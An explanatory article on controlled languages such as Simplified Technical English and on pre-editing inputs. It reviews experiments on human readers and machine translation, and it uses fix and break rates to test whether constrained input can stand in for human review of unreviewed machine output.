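# Controlled natural languages and pre-editing as a safety control for unreviewed AI output

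## What controlled languages and pre-editing are, and how their effect is counted

A controlled natural language is a version of an ordinary language whose vocabulary and grammar are restricted by explicit rules. Aircraft manufacturers write maintenance manuals in one, and air traffic controllers use another to talk to pilots. The restrictions are meant to reduce misunderstanding. For decades the readers were people, often mechanics working in a second language. Since the early 1980s companies have also used such languages to prepare text for translation software, and people who build products on language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) now write comparable rules for the requests they send to the models.

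Pre-editing is the wider practice of changing a text before a machine processes it, so that the machine makes fewer errors. A pre-editor might split a long sentence in two or replace "it" with a noun. Pre-editing a finished draft into a controlled language has the same result as writing in that language from the start, and differs mostly in who does the work and when.

In post-editing, a person corrects the machine's output before anyone uses it. ISO (2017), the international standards body, set requirements for full human post-editing of machine translation in its standard 18587, which also defines a lighter form of post-editing. The standard is being revised, and DIN (2026), the German standards body, lists the draft under a new title that includes the phrase "non-human translation output". Pre-editing and post-editing both overlap with controlled languages. ISO's *Language resource management*,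 which specifies the basic principles of controlled languages, lists pre-editing and post-editing of machine translation among their applications.

Unreviewed output is machine output that no person has checked before it reaches its user. Examples include an automatically translated product page shown to a shopper and a chatbot's answer sent straight to a customer.

### Languages for people and languages for programs

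Kuhn's *A Survey and Classification of Controlled Natural Languages* (2015) provides the standard classification and collects 100 English-based examples going back to 1930. Kuhn defines a controlled natural language as a deliberately designed language that has exactly one natural language as its base, differs from that base mainly by restricting words, grammar or meanings, and is one that speakers of the base language can still understand without much trouble. This definition excludes professional jargon, which develops without deliberate design, and programming languages, which ordinary speakers cannot read. It excludes even COBOL, whose commands consist largely of English words.

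Of the 100 languages that fit that definition, 45 aim to help people understand one another, 22 aim at translation and 54 aim to represent formal logic in readable sentences. Many of the translation languages also aim at human comprehension, but only three of the 100 combine comprehension with formal logic. In practice, then, one group is for human readers and translators and comes mostly from industry, and another is for automated reasoning and comes mostly from universities.

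Simplified Technical English, the language of aircraft manuals, is one of the controlled languages designed for human readers. Kuhn gives the example "These safety precautions are the minimum necessary for work in a fuel tank." A mechanic understands this at once, but a program would have to work out which precautions "these" refers to and what makes them necessary, because the language's rules don't specify either. Kuhn grades precision from 1 (ordinary English) to 5 (propositional logic) and gives Simplified Technical English a 2, meaning that ambiguity is much rarer than usual but still too common for reliable automatic interpretation.

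Attempto Controlled English, which academics first presented in 1996, gets a 4. One example sentence is "A customer owns a card that is invalid or that is damaged." A program can turn any sentence of this language into a logical formula by a fixed procedure. The formula for the example means that a customer and a card exist, the customer owns the card, and the card is invalid or damaged.

Across Kuhn's languages, the more precise ones tend to express less (a correlation of −0.66) and look less natural (−0.67). Attempto sentences look like English, but Kuhn finds that longer Attempto texts do not flow. Nobody has found a way to write a whole maintenance manual, with its warnings, explanations and exceptions, in a language that a program can parse without ambiguity and a mechanic can read comfortably. A fixed parsing procedure prevents a sentence from being misread, but a translation system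 or language model that reads Simplified Technical English still has to interpret it, so it can still misread it.

### How the rules of Simplified Technical English work

Simplified Technical English (STE) exists because most people who maintain aircraft did not grow up speaking English. Maintworld's *The Role of Simplified Technical English in Aviation Maintenance* reports that 80% of aviation operating, maintenance and support staff are not native English speakers. It also reproduces an instruction from a real manual that begins "Round the edges of the round cap" and then uses "round" in several other senses. The English is correct, but a reader with a limited vocabulary could easily get lost.

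STE addresses this first through its dictionary, in which each approved word generally has one meaning. The technical writer Mike Unwalla gave the classic example in a 2004 overview for the magazine *Communicator*, available on the website of Unwalla's documentation business, TechScribe: "Replace the filter" can mean that the mechanic should put back the old filter or install a new one. A mechanic who wrongly chooses the first meaning may leave a dirty filter in an engine. The dictionary uses "replace" for the second meaning. In the copy that the nuclear company Valar Atomics has put online, the entry for "change" gives "Replace the damaged valve" as the way to say that a damaged valve should be swapped for another. Similarly, according to the *Frequently Asked Questions* of STEMG, the group that maintains STE, "fall" means to move down by the force of gravity and never to decrease, and "about"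 means "concerned with" and never "approximately". Where English has several words for the same thing, STE picks one, so writers use "start" instead of "begin", "commence" or "initiate".

Each word also has only one part of speech. "Oil" is a noun, so a writer can say "The oil is contaminated" but not "Oil the bearings liberally", which needs a different verb, as in "Apply oil to the bearings". "Check" is also a noun, so the writer tells a mechanic to do a check of the lights, not to check them.

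The rules also limit an instruction to 20 words and a descriptive sentence to 25. Each sentence gives one instruction, unless the reader has to do two things at the same time. Instructions use the command form ("Install the component"), and any condition the reader must know first comes at the start. No more than three nouns may appear in a row, so in Unwalla's example, "Runway light connection resistance calibration" becomes "Calibration of the resistance on a runway light connection".

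ASD, the European aerospace and defense industry association that owns STE, released the current edition, Issue 9, on January 15, 2025. It has 53 writing rules in nine sections, about 900 approved words, and about 1,200 words that writers should avoid, with suggested alternatives. *From Specification to Standard* (Zambrini and Chiarello, 2025), written by two members of the maintenance group, gives 875 approved entries and roughly 1,400 unapproved ones. Companies also add their own technical nouns and verbs, so neither count of approved words is an upper limit on the vocabulary.

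Unwalla, who favors controlled language, warned that a sentence can follow every rule of grammar and STE and still be ambiguous. A rule checker is a program that flags sentences that break the rules of a controlled language. TechScribe lists the gaps in its own checker in *Term checker rules for ASD-STE100 issue 9*. The checker catches contractions but misses words the writer has left out. It cannot distinguish instructions from descriptions, so it flags the passive voice everywhere, including where STE permits it. The dictionary is meant to ensure that writers use approved words in their approved senses, but the checker cannot verify that they do.

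A rule can also change the meaning of a text. STE does not allow the present perfect tense, so "We have received reports that the engines are defective" has to become "We received reports that the engines are defective". Unwalla pointed out that the two differ slightly in meaning. STEMG maintains that STE does not change the meaning of technical texts if the writer uses it correctly, and it recommends that writers have advanced English and know the equipment well. Making a text easier for the reader requires more knowledge from the writer, and a writer who lacks it can turn a correct instruction into a wrong one.

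### From Basic English to the aerospace standard

Charles Ogden published Basic English, the first widely known controlled English, in 1930 as a common language for politics, business and science. It had 850 root words and only 18 verbs, which Ogden combined with prepositions to replace other verbs, so that "put in" stood for "insert". STE, which came later, prohibits almost all such combinations. Its instructions for aircraft mechanics use "extinguish" instead of "put out", because a learner who knows "put" and "out" cannot work out the meaning of "put out" from its parts.

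Caterpillar, the maker of earthmoving machines, introduced the first industrial version, Caterpillar Fundamental English, in 1971. The company had more than 20,000 publications for people who spoke over 50 languages, and it hoped to avoid translating its service manuals. The language had between 800 and 1,000 words, and foreign mechanics learned it in 30 lessons. Caterpillar gave it up in 1982. According to Kuhn, one reason was that the company could not enforce the guidelines in its own writers' documents.

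The aerospace language began in 1979, when the Association of European Airlines asked AECMA, the manufacturers' association that later became part of ASD, to look into a shared controlled English. Some manuals were in American English and others in British English, and companies such as Fokker and Aeritalia were writing in English as a foreign language. AECMA set up a working group in 1983, which chose a core of about 900 words from an analysis of existing maintenance documents. AECMA published the group's guide in 1986 as AECMA Simplified English. The name changed to ASD Simplified Technical English after a merger in 2004.

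The word list has changed little since. Zambrini and Chiarello (2026), in *Lexical Management in a Controlled Dictionary*, traced the entries under A, B and C through thirteen editions and found that 65–75% of them had not changed in substance. Most of the growth was in words to avoid. Some entries changed status, such as "activate", which was unapproved from 1986 until Issue 9 approved it in 2025 with a restricted meaning.

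### The claim that well-constrained input needs no review

Caterpillar started again in 1991, this time planning to translate by machine. Its second controlled language, Caterpillar Technical English, had about 70,000 terms with narrow meanings, where the first had fewer than a thousand with broad ones. An authoring tool enforced the rules as people wrote. The translation software was KANT, from Carnegie Mellon University. In *An Efficient Interlingua Translation System for Multi-lingual Document Production*, Mitamura, Nyberg and Carbonell (1991) described controlling how the source text was written so that no one would have to interpret it or post-edit the translation. In *KANT*, Mitamura, Nyberg and Carbonell (1994) wrote that the system achieved high accuracy "with no need for post-editing" because the source language was controlled and the subject well defined.

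The strong form of the claim tested here is that outputs need no review if inputs are well constrained. A company that puts a fixed form in front of a language model and sends the answers directly to customers relies on this claim.

KANT is a good first example because its mechanism was visible. The program parsed each sentence, built a language-independent representation of its meaning, and generated the translation from that. Writers had to avoid constructions that confuse a parser, so they could write "slots which are located on the rear" but not "slots located on the rear". The rules could not ban every ambiguity. The grammar of "Clean the ventilation slots with your vacuum cleaner" allows a reading in which the slots have a vacuum cleaner. KANT ruled this out with a hand-built model of the subject matter, which classed a vacuum cleaner as a cleaning instrument and did not allow a slot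 to have one. So the input rules were not enough on their own, even in a system designed around them.

The evidence in 1991 was a test on just over 200 sentences, with 100% accuracy. That is impressive for its time, but zero errors in 200 trials is statistically compatible with a true error rate of up to about 1.5%, or 150 wrong sentences in a manual of 10,000. The sentences were also "pre-authored", so the test measured the system on input that already suited it. A score on controlled sentences alone cannot show how much the control contributed, because that depends on how the same system would have done without it.

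### Counting what a rule fixes and what it breaks

To separate those things, take a set of inputs as people naturally write them and run the system. Some share of the outputs is wrong. Call that share p, the baseline error rate. Then apply the rule to the same inputs and run the system again. Some outputs that were wrong come out right, and their share of the previously wrong outputs is the fix rate, f. Some outputs that were right come out wrong, and their share of the previously right outputs is the break rate, b. The errors that remain are the ones the rule failed to fix plus the ones it created:

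new error rate = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)b

The rule helps only if it fixes more outputs than it breaks, meaning that pf is larger than (1 − p)b. Dividing both sides by pb gives the break-even condition:

f/b > (1 − p)/p

The right-hand side is the number of right outputs for every wrong one. At a baseline error rate of 10%, that number is nine, so the rule must be more than nine times as likely to fix a given wrong output as to break a given right one. At 2%, it must be more than 49 times as likely.

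The condition can be checked with a useless rule under which each output comes out wrong with probability p, whether or not it was wrong before. At a baseline error rate of 10%, this rule fixes 90% of the errors but also breaks 10% of the right outputs. The ratio of the two rates is exactly nine, and the error rate doesn't change. Language models can produce the same effect because they can give different answers to the same request, so measuring fix and break rates on them also requires rerunning the unchanged inputs.

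In an invented example, a system produces 1,000 outputs, and a rule has a fix rate of 40% and a break rate of 2%. Measured rates come from experiments on translation systems. The last column shows what happens if the inputs are left unchanged and a reviewer catches 70% of the errors.

| Baseline error rate | Errors without the rule | Fixed | Broken | Errors with the rule | Errors with a reviewer and no rule |
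|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 40 | 18 | 78 | 30 |
| 5% | 50 | 20 | 19 | 49 | 15 |
| 2% | 20 | 8 | about 20 | about 32 | 6 |
| 1% | 10 | 4 | about 20 | about 26 | 3 |

Suppose a rule prevents a fraction f = 40% of errors but introduces errors into a fraction b = 2% of outputs that would otherwise be correct. In 1,000 outputs with a 10% baseline error rate, the rule reduces errors from 100 to 78. With a 2% baseline, it increases them from 20 to about 32. The rule reduces errors only when the baseline error rate is above b/(f + b), which here is just under 4.8%.

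People do not always follow rules, as Caterpillar discovered. If only a share c of the inputs follow the rule, f and b are both multiplied by c. With half the inputs compliant, the 100 errors fall to 89 instead of 78, and the 20 rise to about 26 instead of 32. Partial compliance weakens the effect of any rule, but it never turns a good rule into a bad one or the reverse, because c cancels out of the ratio f/b.

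A reviewer who catches and corrects a share d of the errors reduces the error rate from p to p(1 − d). This assumes that the reviewer introduces no new errors, which favors the reviewer; one who wrongly "corrects" good output needs a break rate too. To match a reviewer who catches 70% of errors, a rule with a 2% break rate needs a fix rate of 88% when the baseline error rate is 10%. When the baseline is 2%, the rule can't match the reviewer at any fix rate. Even if it fixed every original error, it would introduce about 20 new ones per 1,000 outputs, while the reviewer would leave 6 errors uncorrected.

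The same rule becomes less useful as the model improves, because there are fewer wrong outputs for it to repair and more right outputs for it to spoil. A rule that fixes 40% of wrong outputs breaks even if it spoils 4.4% of right outputs when the baseline error rate is 10%, but only 0.8% when the baseline error rate is 2%.

This assumes that f and b stay constant, which they probably do not. A stronger model already handles many of the ambiguities that a rule would remove, so its remaining errors are more likely to have other causes, and f should fall. Odd wording may also cause fewer errors in a stronger model, which would lower b. Which of them falls faster has to be measured, and a fix rate from an old system is weak evidence about a new one.

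Many studies report only the error rate before and after a rule is applied, which isn't enough to predict the rule's effect on the next model. A drop from 10% to 7.8% could come from the rule in the table, or equally from a rule that fixes 22% of errors and introduces none, which would keep helping however low the baseline error rate was. This problem is harder to avoid in experiments on human readers, which measure the reader's answer or action instead of the output. Nobody can read a text for the first time twice, so researchers usually compare two groups of people and can't see which individual mistakes the rule prevented or caused. The formula also counts all errors equally, although a wrong torque value is more serious than a clumsy phrase.

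Rules can still help when the average error rate is low, because errors cluster. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 inputs are hard and account for 15 of the 20 errors. Applying the rule from the table to only those 100 cuts their errors from 15 to about 11, so the total falls from 20 to about 16 instead of rising to 32. But somebody has to know which inputs are hard before the system runs.

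## Experiments on people reading controlled English

The aerospace industry adopted STE years before testing it on readers. According to AeroSafety World's *Simplifying the Technicalities* (2007), international standards for aircraft maintenance documents have required the language since 1987, the year after the first guide appeared. In 1988 D. E. Hinson noted that AECMA claimed to have based the language on readability research, and asked what that research was and whether anyone had studied the manuals in use. *To What Extent Does Text Simplification Entail a More Optimized Comprehension* (Jahchan, Condamines and Cannesson, 2016) quotes this challenge and dates the first wave of experiments to the mid-1990s.

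The delay may have occurred partly because the rules look sensible. Richard Wojcik of Boeing told AeroSafety World that any good technical writer would apply many of them anyway.

### Reading tests in the 1990s

Shubert and colleagues ran the first of these experiments in 1995, on 121 engineering students, 90 of them native speakers of English. According to Jahchan's *To What Extent Does Text Simplification Improve Human Comprehension?* (2019), each student read either a harder or an easier aircraft maintenance procedure, in STE or in the original wording, then answered multiple-choice questions and marked where in the document each answer was.

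On the harder procedure, native speakers averaged 18.65 with STE and 15.5 with the original, a gain of about 20%. On the easier one they averaged 17.14 with STE and 17.8 without, which was not a significant difference. Non-native speakers showed a similar pattern and seemed to gain more, but the 31 people were spread over four documents, and about eight per group is too few for a reliable comparison with the native speakers. STE didn't make either group faster, and on the easier procedure its readers took slightly longer.

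The lack of improvement on the easy procedure fits the break-even condition for rules in general, because a rewrite can only remove errors that the original causes. It's less clear which part of the rewrite helped on the hard procedure. One original warning put the risk of injury at the end of a 24-word sentence about spring-loaded latches, while the STE version gave that risk its own sentence. One of the test questions asked what could happen to someone who stood on the doors. Elsewhere, the STE version added an instruction to discard a part, where the original only had instructions to find and remove it. The experiment compared two documents, so it can't separate the effect of restricted language from the effect of stating information more explicitly.

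Chervak, Drury and Ouellette (1996), in *Simplified English for aircraft workcards*, tested 175 practicing technicians, who came from eight major airlines according to Jahchan. A work card is a sheet of instructions for one maintenance job. The researchers prepared two easy and two difficult Boeing cards in both STE and ordinary English, each in two page layouts, for a total of 16 cards. Layout had no effect. The share of correct answers rose from 76% with ordinary English to 86% with STE, and among non-native speakers from 67% to 87%. The difference between STE and ordinary English was significant on the difficult cards but not on the easy ones.

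STE cut the technicians' wrong answers by about two fifths overall (from 24% to 14%) and by three fifths among non-native speakers (from 33% to 13%). These are the best published results for STE, but the result for non-native speakers comes from 18 people, about nine per version.

Two studies then tested non-native readers, the people STE is supposed to help most. In *The use of Simplified English to improve task comprehension*, Eckert (1997) gave Boeing task cards to 148 students, mechanics and instructors at aviation schools in Mexico. Scores were somewhat higher with STE, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. In *Effect of AECMA simplified English on the comprehension of aircraft maintenance procedures*, Stewart (1998) tested 41 electronics students from 21 countries at a technical school in British Columbia. The results again favored STE, but not significantly, and weaker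 readers seemed to benefit more than stronger ones.

A null result from 41 people is weak evidence of no effect. A study that splits 41 people into two roughly equal groups has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.9 standard deviations, which would be very large for a change in wording. Eckert's sample could reliably detect a difference about half that size, so its null result is harder to dismiss, and it fits poorly with the 20-point gain among Chervak's 18 non-native technicians. In total, the two studies that found STE significantly better tested 49 non-native readers, and the two that didn't tested 189.

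Jahchan's comparison also covers a master's thesis by Chervak on engine repair, bringing the total to five experiments from the 1990s. Two found a significant advantage for STE and three did not, but the averages favored STE in all five. If the language made no difference, all five would favor STE about one time in 32. The most likely explanation is a small real benefit. The significant results appeared in a journal and in conference proceedings, while the other three are theses, which universities keep regardless of the results. Some disappointing tests by companies may therefore never have been published, and the published gains are probably too high.

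A later test of a different controlled language had similar results. In 2012 Temnikova had 104 volunteers read emergency instructions online, some in the original wording and some in a controlled language for crisis management. Jahchan reports that readers did better with the simplified versions of certain texts, but that neither accuracy nor speed improved significantly overall.

### Servicing an engine

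Chervak and Drury (2002), in *Effects of job instruction on maintenance task performance*, tested people on carrying out a procedure instead of answering questions about it. They gave experienced and inexperienced people an easy and a difficult job on a small internal combustion engine and counted their errors. The instructions came in three versions: the original, STE, and a hybrid of the two. People made fewer errors with STE than with the original, and more errors with the hybrid. Unlike in the reading tests, the effect of the wording did not depend on the person's experience or the difficulty of the job.

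The hybrid result suggests that a manual only partly converted to a controlled language, whether by a team or a rule checker, could be worse than an unconverted one. In the simple calculation of fix and break rates, partial compliance can reduce a rule's benefit but can't make the rule harmful, because the calculation treats every input separately. But the sentences of a manual all go to the same reader. A reader who has learned from one step that "replace" means "install a new one" may apply that meaning in the next step, where the writer used the word loosely. This explanation is a guess, since the experiment didn't test why the hybrid failed.

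Chervak's 1996 thesis gives some reason for caution. Jahchan describes its experiment, which was very similar and used lawnmower engines. Nine student mechanics and nine experienced ones, all native speakers, worked from STE or ordinary instructions while the researcher timed and filmed them. STE did not significantly reduce errors or time, but with at most nine people per version, the experiment could have detected only a very large effect. The thesis and the article may describe stages of the same work, in which case they shouldn't count as two independent tests.

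Nobody has measured the effect of controlled English on accidents. Serious accidents are rare, and most have several causes, so a study would need a very large number of flights. It would also need a comparison group, which is hard to find because the standards have required the same controlled English of every manufacturer that follows them since 1987. Comparing the years before and after 1987 wouldn't isolate the effect of the language, because aircraft, training and inspection also changed.

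### Tests at repair stations outside the United States

Airlines increasingly send aircraft to repair stations in countries where few people speak English at work, and in the 2000s the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wanted to know whether this caused errors. Drury and Ma (2005), in *Language error in aviation maintenance*, questioned and tested 254 maintenance staff at nine sites in Chinese-speaking countries. The staff reported that four of the seven kinds of language error in the survey happened about four or five times a year. The researchers then tried several aids on a work document. Only a Chinese translation made a significant difference, making people about 10% faster.

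Accuracy hardly changed, because people worked at whatever speed kept it constant. A technician who finds a text difficult usually slows down, so bad writing may waste time before it causes mistakes. An untimed test that records only right and wrong answers would miss part of the benefit of clearer wording. However, none of the 1990s experiments found that STE saved time either.

The larger FAA study, by Drury, Ma and Marin, covered 941 people at 19 sites in Asia, Europe, Latin America and the United States. AeroSafety World reports how each aid did:

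- STE "had no consistent effect" on errors among non-native speakers outside the United States.
- A bilingual coach and a glossary of terms had no significant effect either, although many repair stations use them.
- Translation into the local language was the only aid that consistently prevented misunderstanding. A partial translation that left the technical terms in English worked as well as a full one.

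The researchers also found that people with better reading skills had fewer language errors, and they recommended training in English.

The result for STE surprised them, because earlier work in the United States had found that it helped non-native speakers. They suggested that it may be less useful where the local language is not English. A technician who has moved to an English-speaking country uses the language all day, whereas one in Shanghai or Mexico City may see it only in manuals. STE still requires the reader to know several hundred English words and basic grammar. People who know less than that won't follow the controlled version any better than the original, and people who know much more can read both. The gains would then go to readers in between, which would reconcile the strong American results with Eckert's weak ones from Mexico. No experiment has recruited enough readers at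 every level of ability to check this.

In the same article, Philip Shawcross of the International Civil Aviation English Association described translation as costly and slow, and in 2007 he thought computer-assisted translation of technical texts was still far from reliable. Partly for these reasons, the industry kept its manuals in English and tried to improve the English.

### Which rules do the work

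All of these experiments tested a controlled language as a whole. A company that wants to write its own rules needs to know which ones matter, but the evidence on individual rules is recent and limited. Martel, Arguel and colleagues (2026), in *User-Centered Approach to Designing and Evaluating Controlled Languages in the Nuclear Industry*, tested each of ten rules for French nuclear procedures separately, on 55 nuclear engineers and 34 people with no nuclear knowledge.

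For each rule, the researchers took sentences that broke it and rewrote them to follow it. They also wrote cooking instructions with the same grammar, so that nuclear knowledge couldn't help anyone guess the meaning. Participants memorized a three-digit number, read a sentence, judged a statement about it (yes, no, maybe or don't know), and then recalled the number. The number was meant to occupy working memory so that participants would have to rely on the wording.

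| Rule | Effect on correct answers |
|---|---|
| Use positive wording instead of negation | Helped all readers |
| Write quantities as numerals | Helped all readers |
| Write limits as "X or more" or "X or less" | Helped all readers |
| Mark conditions with "if" and "otherwise" | Helped on cooking sentences, not on nuclear ones |
| Keep sentences to 25 words | None |
| Repeat the noun instead of using a pronoun | None |
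| Put the condition before the main clause | None |
| Use the infinitive for commands (a French convention) | None |
| Use "must be" for a required state | None |
| Use mathematical symbols for inequalities | None |

Two of the rules that had no measurable effect, the 25-word limit and putting the condition first, have close equivalents in STE. The three rules that helped everyone each remove a small mental step, such as reversing a negation or converting a spelled-out number. The result for "if" and "otherwise" suggests that engineers use their knowledge of the plant to interpret an unclear condition, so a test on experts with familiar material could miss an ambiguity that would confuse a newcomer.

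The study is small, with twenty original instructions for ten rules. That makes about two sentences per rule in each subject area, so a quirk in one sentence can decide the outcome. Martel and colleagues found that a statistically significant interaction for the sentence limit (p = 0.003) reflected differences between particular sentences. The finding on "if" and "otherwise" rests on the same kind of interaction with the same p-value, so somebody should repeat it before relying on it. Of the 89 participants, 41 left after the first half, so two of the three helpful rules were tested on only 48 people. Showing one sentence at a time is also a weak test of pronouns, which mostly cause trouble when they refer back to an earlier sentence.

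A controlled language can also be too terse. Airbus cockpit messages use a much terser language than STE, with instructions such as "Engine 1.....off". In Jahchan's third experiment, 140 people, some of them pilots, followed instructions on a simulated control panel, written either in this form or as short ordinary sentences such as "Turn off Engine 1". They made fewer mistakes with the sentences and, under time pressure, also responded faster to them, although the sentences were longer. When they had three times as long to respond, they were faster with the terse form but still less accurate. Many people read "Engine 1.....on" as a report that the engine was on, when it was an order to start it. Some experienced users preferred the terse form but did better with the sentences, so asking users which version they prefer can't replace testing.

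In a 1976 NASA study of spoken cockpit warnings, which Jahchan and colleagues summarize, pilots similarly responded about a second sooner to "The fuel pressure is low" than to "Fuel low", even counting the extra time the longer message took to play. STE already forbids writers to drop verbs to save space, so "Rotary switch to INPUT" has to become "Set the rotary switch to INPUT".

The more general worry is that controlled English can lose cohesion, the links that show how one sentence relates to the next. Rules that shorten sentences tend to cut words like "because", "so" and "which". Readers who know the subject can supply the connection themselves, but beginners often can't, and a simplified manual should serve them too.

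Wang and Friginal (2025), in *From Tradition to Innovation?*, looked for this problem in an 8.2-million-word collection of maintenance manuals for two generations of the same airliner. They took sentences from the manuals, changed one feature in each, and scored both versions with Coh-Metrix, a program that estimates how easy a text is to read. In one pair, they split a sentence with two conditions joined by "and" into two sentences with one condition each. The split version scored 68 percentile points higher for simple grammar and 54 points lower for links between verbs.

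The same pair contains a more serious problem that the scores don't reflect. In the original, the technician does a step only if there will be a hard freeze and the tires will freeze to the ground. After the split, either condition alone is enough. Anyone who splits sentences to meet a length limit, by hand or with software, can make this mistake, and a rule checker would pass the result.

The study is weak evidence about readers, though, because it used ten sentence pairs and no human participants. Deleting the word "that" in two places moved the score for links between ideas by 72 percentile points, which is better evidence that such scores are unstable on short passages than that anyone's understanding changed. The article's text and tables also disagree on which generation of manuals uses some of these features more. The cohesion objection is plausible because older research on reading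 supports it, and a fairly inexpensive experiment on technicians could settle it. Wang and Friginal also note that STE requires writers to keep "that" before a subordinate clause, so at least one of its rules helps cohesion.

### Readers who can ask

In the FAA study, the two most commonly reported signs of a language error at the repair stations were that the mechanic or inspector asked for help or looked puzzled. Both usually appeared early in the job, well before anyone had made a maintenance error or released the aircraft. A technician's confusion therefore gives colleagues a warning they can act on.

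The warning fails when someone misreads a text without noticing. AeroSafety World repeats an anecdote from the International Civil Aviation Organization about a bulletin that "proscribed" (banned) a procedure. The technician read the word as "prescribed" and carried the procedure out. In another case, a Japanese airliner flew for five days without batteries in a system that helps open the emergency exits. Seven of the eight replacement battery cases were empty, and the mechanic who should have checked them had reportedly misread the English manual. There was a second check, but it depended on the checker understanding English.

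People taking a reading test can't consult a colleague, so STE prevents some errors in the test that a technician in a hangar would have noticed and asked about. STE therefore probably has a smaller effect on finished repairs than on test scores.

A translation program doesn't flag an unclear sentence, and language models often answer where a person would ask for clarification, so an ambiguity in the input is more likely to reach the output. Removing it beforehand could therefore help software more than it helps a technician. These experiments don't show how large that benefit would be, because the clearest gains went to people with limited English who were reading difficult procedures, and a current language model can process far more English than the STE dictionary contains. Limits on sentence length mainly save the reader effort, which may do nothing for a program. The rule that gives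 each word one meaning removes a wrong interpretation that a program could choose just as a mechanic could.

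## Experiments on machine translation when people apply the rules

Researchers can test a rule more cleanly on a translation program than on a person. The program can translate a sentence both before and after the rule is applied, and researchers can compare the two translations to get the fix rate and the break rate directly. The most complete count of this kind used software from 2016. The rules helped the older kinds of system but did little for the neural one, which is now the dominant kind.

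### Rule-based and statistical systems

Until about 2016, most translation software was either rule-based or statistical. A rule-based system analyzes a sentence with a hand-written grammar and dictionary, as KANT did. A statistical system chooses the most probable combination of words and phrases based on counts from existing translations. Results on both kinds are now mainly of historical interest, but many of the rules still in use date from that period.

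In *Impact of Controlled Language on Translation Quality and Post-editing*, Aikawa, Schwartz and colleagues (2007) took 520 English sentences from Microsoft's technical documents and prepared two versions of each, one that broke a rule and one that followed it. The rules fell into 21 categories. Microsoft's statistical system translated both versions into Arabic, Chinese, Dutch and French, and three raters scored each translation from 1 (unacceptable) to 4 (perfect).

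Average scores rose slightly in all four languages, by between 0.10 (Dutch) and 0.22 (French). Post-editors, who corrected the translations, changed 6% to 9% less text in Chinese, Dutch and French, but there was no significant difference in Arabic. The translations of rule-following sentences averaged only 2.5 to 2.7, between "possibly acceptable" and "acceptable", so Microsoft still needed post-editors.

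Formal style and correct spelling were among the five most useful of the 21 categories in all four languages, and correct capitalization was among them in three. Informal wording caused errors because it was missing from the system's training data. "Before I wrap up" became a French phrase about packing something, and the program name Word, written without its capital letter, became "mot", the French for "word". Spelling and capitalization rules only require correct English, which a careful writer would produce without a controlled language. The limit on sentence length ranked in the top five for Chinese and Dutch but last for French.

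O'Brien and Roturier (2007), in *How Portable are Controlled Languages Rules*, compared two of their earlier experiments on rule-based systems that translated English software documentation into German. In one, nine professional translators corrected the output of an IBM system while a program logged their keystrokes. In the other, four translators at the software company Symantec rated how understandable a Systran system's output was before and after someone rewrote the English to follow a rule. Nineteen features of the English text appeared in both experiments. Misspellings, wrong punctuation, sentences longer than 25 words and pronouns with no matching noun in the sentence had a high impact in both. Pronouns that did have a matching noun had little impact, and a rule requiring "in order to" made no difference.

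The sentence-length finding rests on very little evidence. Each experiment included only three sentences over 25 words. Length had a high impact on two of them in one experiment and on one in the other.

Miyata and Fujita (2017), in *Dissecting Human Pre-Editing toward Better Use of Off-the-Shelf Machine Translation Systems*, tested how much pre-editing could improve machine translation if effort didn't matter. A Japanese editor with good English rewrote 400 Japanese sentences in small steps, checking the English translation after each step, until it was good enough or she gave up. The translations came from TexTra, a free Japanese system that used statistical methods at the time. She succeeded with 373 sentences, or 93%. She made 12,287 edits in total, about 31 per sentence.

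The pre-editor read every translation, so she was reviewing the output, but she corrected the source instead of the translation. The results for languages she did not check matter more for unreviewed output. Miyata and Fujita also had TexTra translate her 400 original and 400 final sentences into Chinese and Korean, and one evaluator per language scored the translations.

| Target language | Better after editing | Unchanged | Worse after editing |
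|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 138 | 188 | 74 |
| Korean | 134 | 180 | 86 |

The average still rose, but for every two sentences the edits improved, they made more than one worse. A company that translates a manual into twenty languages but tests its wording in only one should expect similar results in the other nineteen.

### Nine German rules on five systems

Marzouk (2021), in *An in-depth analysis of the individual impact of controlled language rules*, selected 216 sentences from ten German user manuals for appliances, software and machines. Each sentence broke one of nine rules from the guidelines of tekom, a German association for technical communication, with 24 sentences per rule. Marzouk rewrote every sentence to follow the rule it broke, using one fixed pattern per rule. At the end of 2016, five free online systems translated both versions into English, producing 2,160 translations.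 One system was rule-based, one was statistical, two were hybrids of those approaches, and one, Google Translate, was neural.

A professional translator marked the errors, and two colleagues each checked half of the annotations. One changed 27% of the annotations they checked and the other changed 31%, so what counted as an error was partly a matter of judgment. Eight translation students, all native English speakers, then rated the style and content of 1,100 of the translations.

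Annotators and raters judged only the words that the rule affected. If a rule turned a passive verb into an active one, only the translation of that verb phrase counted, and Marzouk corrected any mistakes elsewhere in the sentence before the raters saw it. This ties each change to its rule, but a "right" translation may have had errors elsewhere. The experiment could not include a limit on sentence length, because such a limit affects the whole sentence.

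The number of errors fell by 23.5% across all rules and systems, content ratings rose by 2.9%, and style ratings rose by 1.7%. Marzouk also reports how each pair of translations changed, which is rare and lets readers calculate the fix rate and the break rate.

| | Right with the rule | Wrong with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrong without the rule** | 19.8% (fixed) | 25.8% |
| **Right without the rule** | 44.5% | 9.8% (broken) |

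Without the rules, 45.6% of the translations were wrong. This includes 19.8% that were correct once the rules were applied and 25.8% that were wrong either way. With the rules, 35.6% were wrong, made up of the same 25.8% and another 9.8% that had been correct without them. The rules therefore fixed about 43% of the wrong translations (19.8/45.6) and broke about 18% of the correct ones (9.8/54.3).

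The rules spoiled nearly one in five translations that had been right, but they still helped overall because almost half of all translations were wrong to begin with. If the rules fixed and spoiled translations at the same rates on other systems, they would reduce errors only where the baseline error rate was above about 29%. On a system that gets 10% of translations wrong, they would more than double the error rate, to about 22%.

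The size of the improvement also matters in deciding whether people can skip review. Applying the rules cut wrong translations from 45.6% to 35.6%, a relative reduction of 22%. A reviewer would achieve the same by catching and correcting about one error in five. More than a third of the translations were still wrong in the words that the rules were meant to make safe.

The average hides large differences between the rules. The last column below is for the neural system alone.

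| Rule | Effect across the five systems | Neural translations right both with and without the rule (of 24) |
|---|---|---|
| Put the names of buttons and menu items in quotation marks | Helped | 20 |
| Use a plain verb ("clean") instead of a verb and noun ("carry out the cleaning") | Helped | 21 |
| Begin a condition with "if" | Helped | 22 |
| Use a command instead of "is to be done" | Helped | 23 |
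| Avoid participial constructions | Hurt | 17 |
| Avoid the passive | Hurt | 17 |
| Write out both halves of paired compounds | Hurt | 18 |
| Repeat the noun instead of using a pronoun | No clear effect | 20 |
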